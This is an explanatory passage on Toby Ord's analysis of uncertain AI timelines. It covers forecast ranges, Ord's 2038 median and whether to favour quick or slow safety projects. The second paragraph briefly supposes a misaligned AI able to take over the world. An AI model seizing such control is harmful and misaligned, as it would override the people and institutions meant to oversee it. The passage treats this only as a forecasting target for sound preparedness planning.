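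The forecasters' own ranges are also wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the forecast that Ord examined, for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, had an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

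Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and had already doubled the pace of science and technology. His 80% range was from three to 100 years away.

Ord doesn't think this uncertainty excuses doing nothing. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because it probably won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear doesn't work either, because it may not clear until the AI is almost here. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks that people who already work on AI risk may not be preparing enough for a later one.

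People who plan for an early arrival give up slow work. New research fields, organisations and training programmes can take years to produce much, but some then keep growing. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Plans made for an early arrival may also be too closely tailored to today's governments and AI companies. By 2035, different companies could be leading, the balance of power between countries could have changed, and public feeling about AI could be much stronger. If safety advocates keep warning about particular years that then pass without incident, people may stop listening to them.

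Ord uses a book to show how to allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives before a project produces results. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk.

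The answer depends heavily on the forecast. With the four-year capability median used above, the capability has only a 33% chance of taking longer than five years. A five-year project would then have to be about three times as valuable as one that produces results immediately. Ord also wrote before METR's November estimate, and anyone who has since moved their dates earlier should discount slow projects more.

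One commenter on Ord's essay agreed with the wide range but thought most people should still focus on early dates. The commenter argued that early arrival is riskier, that less will have changed by then, and that work done to prepare for it is often still useful if AI arrives later, while work that needs ten years does little good if AI arrives in three. Another commenter thought people were not preparing well enough for early dates, because too many were doing research that needs a long time and too few were trying to gain more time.

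The first commenter's argument is strong for one person choosing a job, but weaker for the field. The thousandth person working on a three-year plan probably adds less than each of the first few working on a ten-year one. A funder can also support both plans, which a single researcher can't easily do. If the capability arrives in three years, the ten-year projects will be mostly wasted, but if it takes fifteen, the field will need people whose training should start now.
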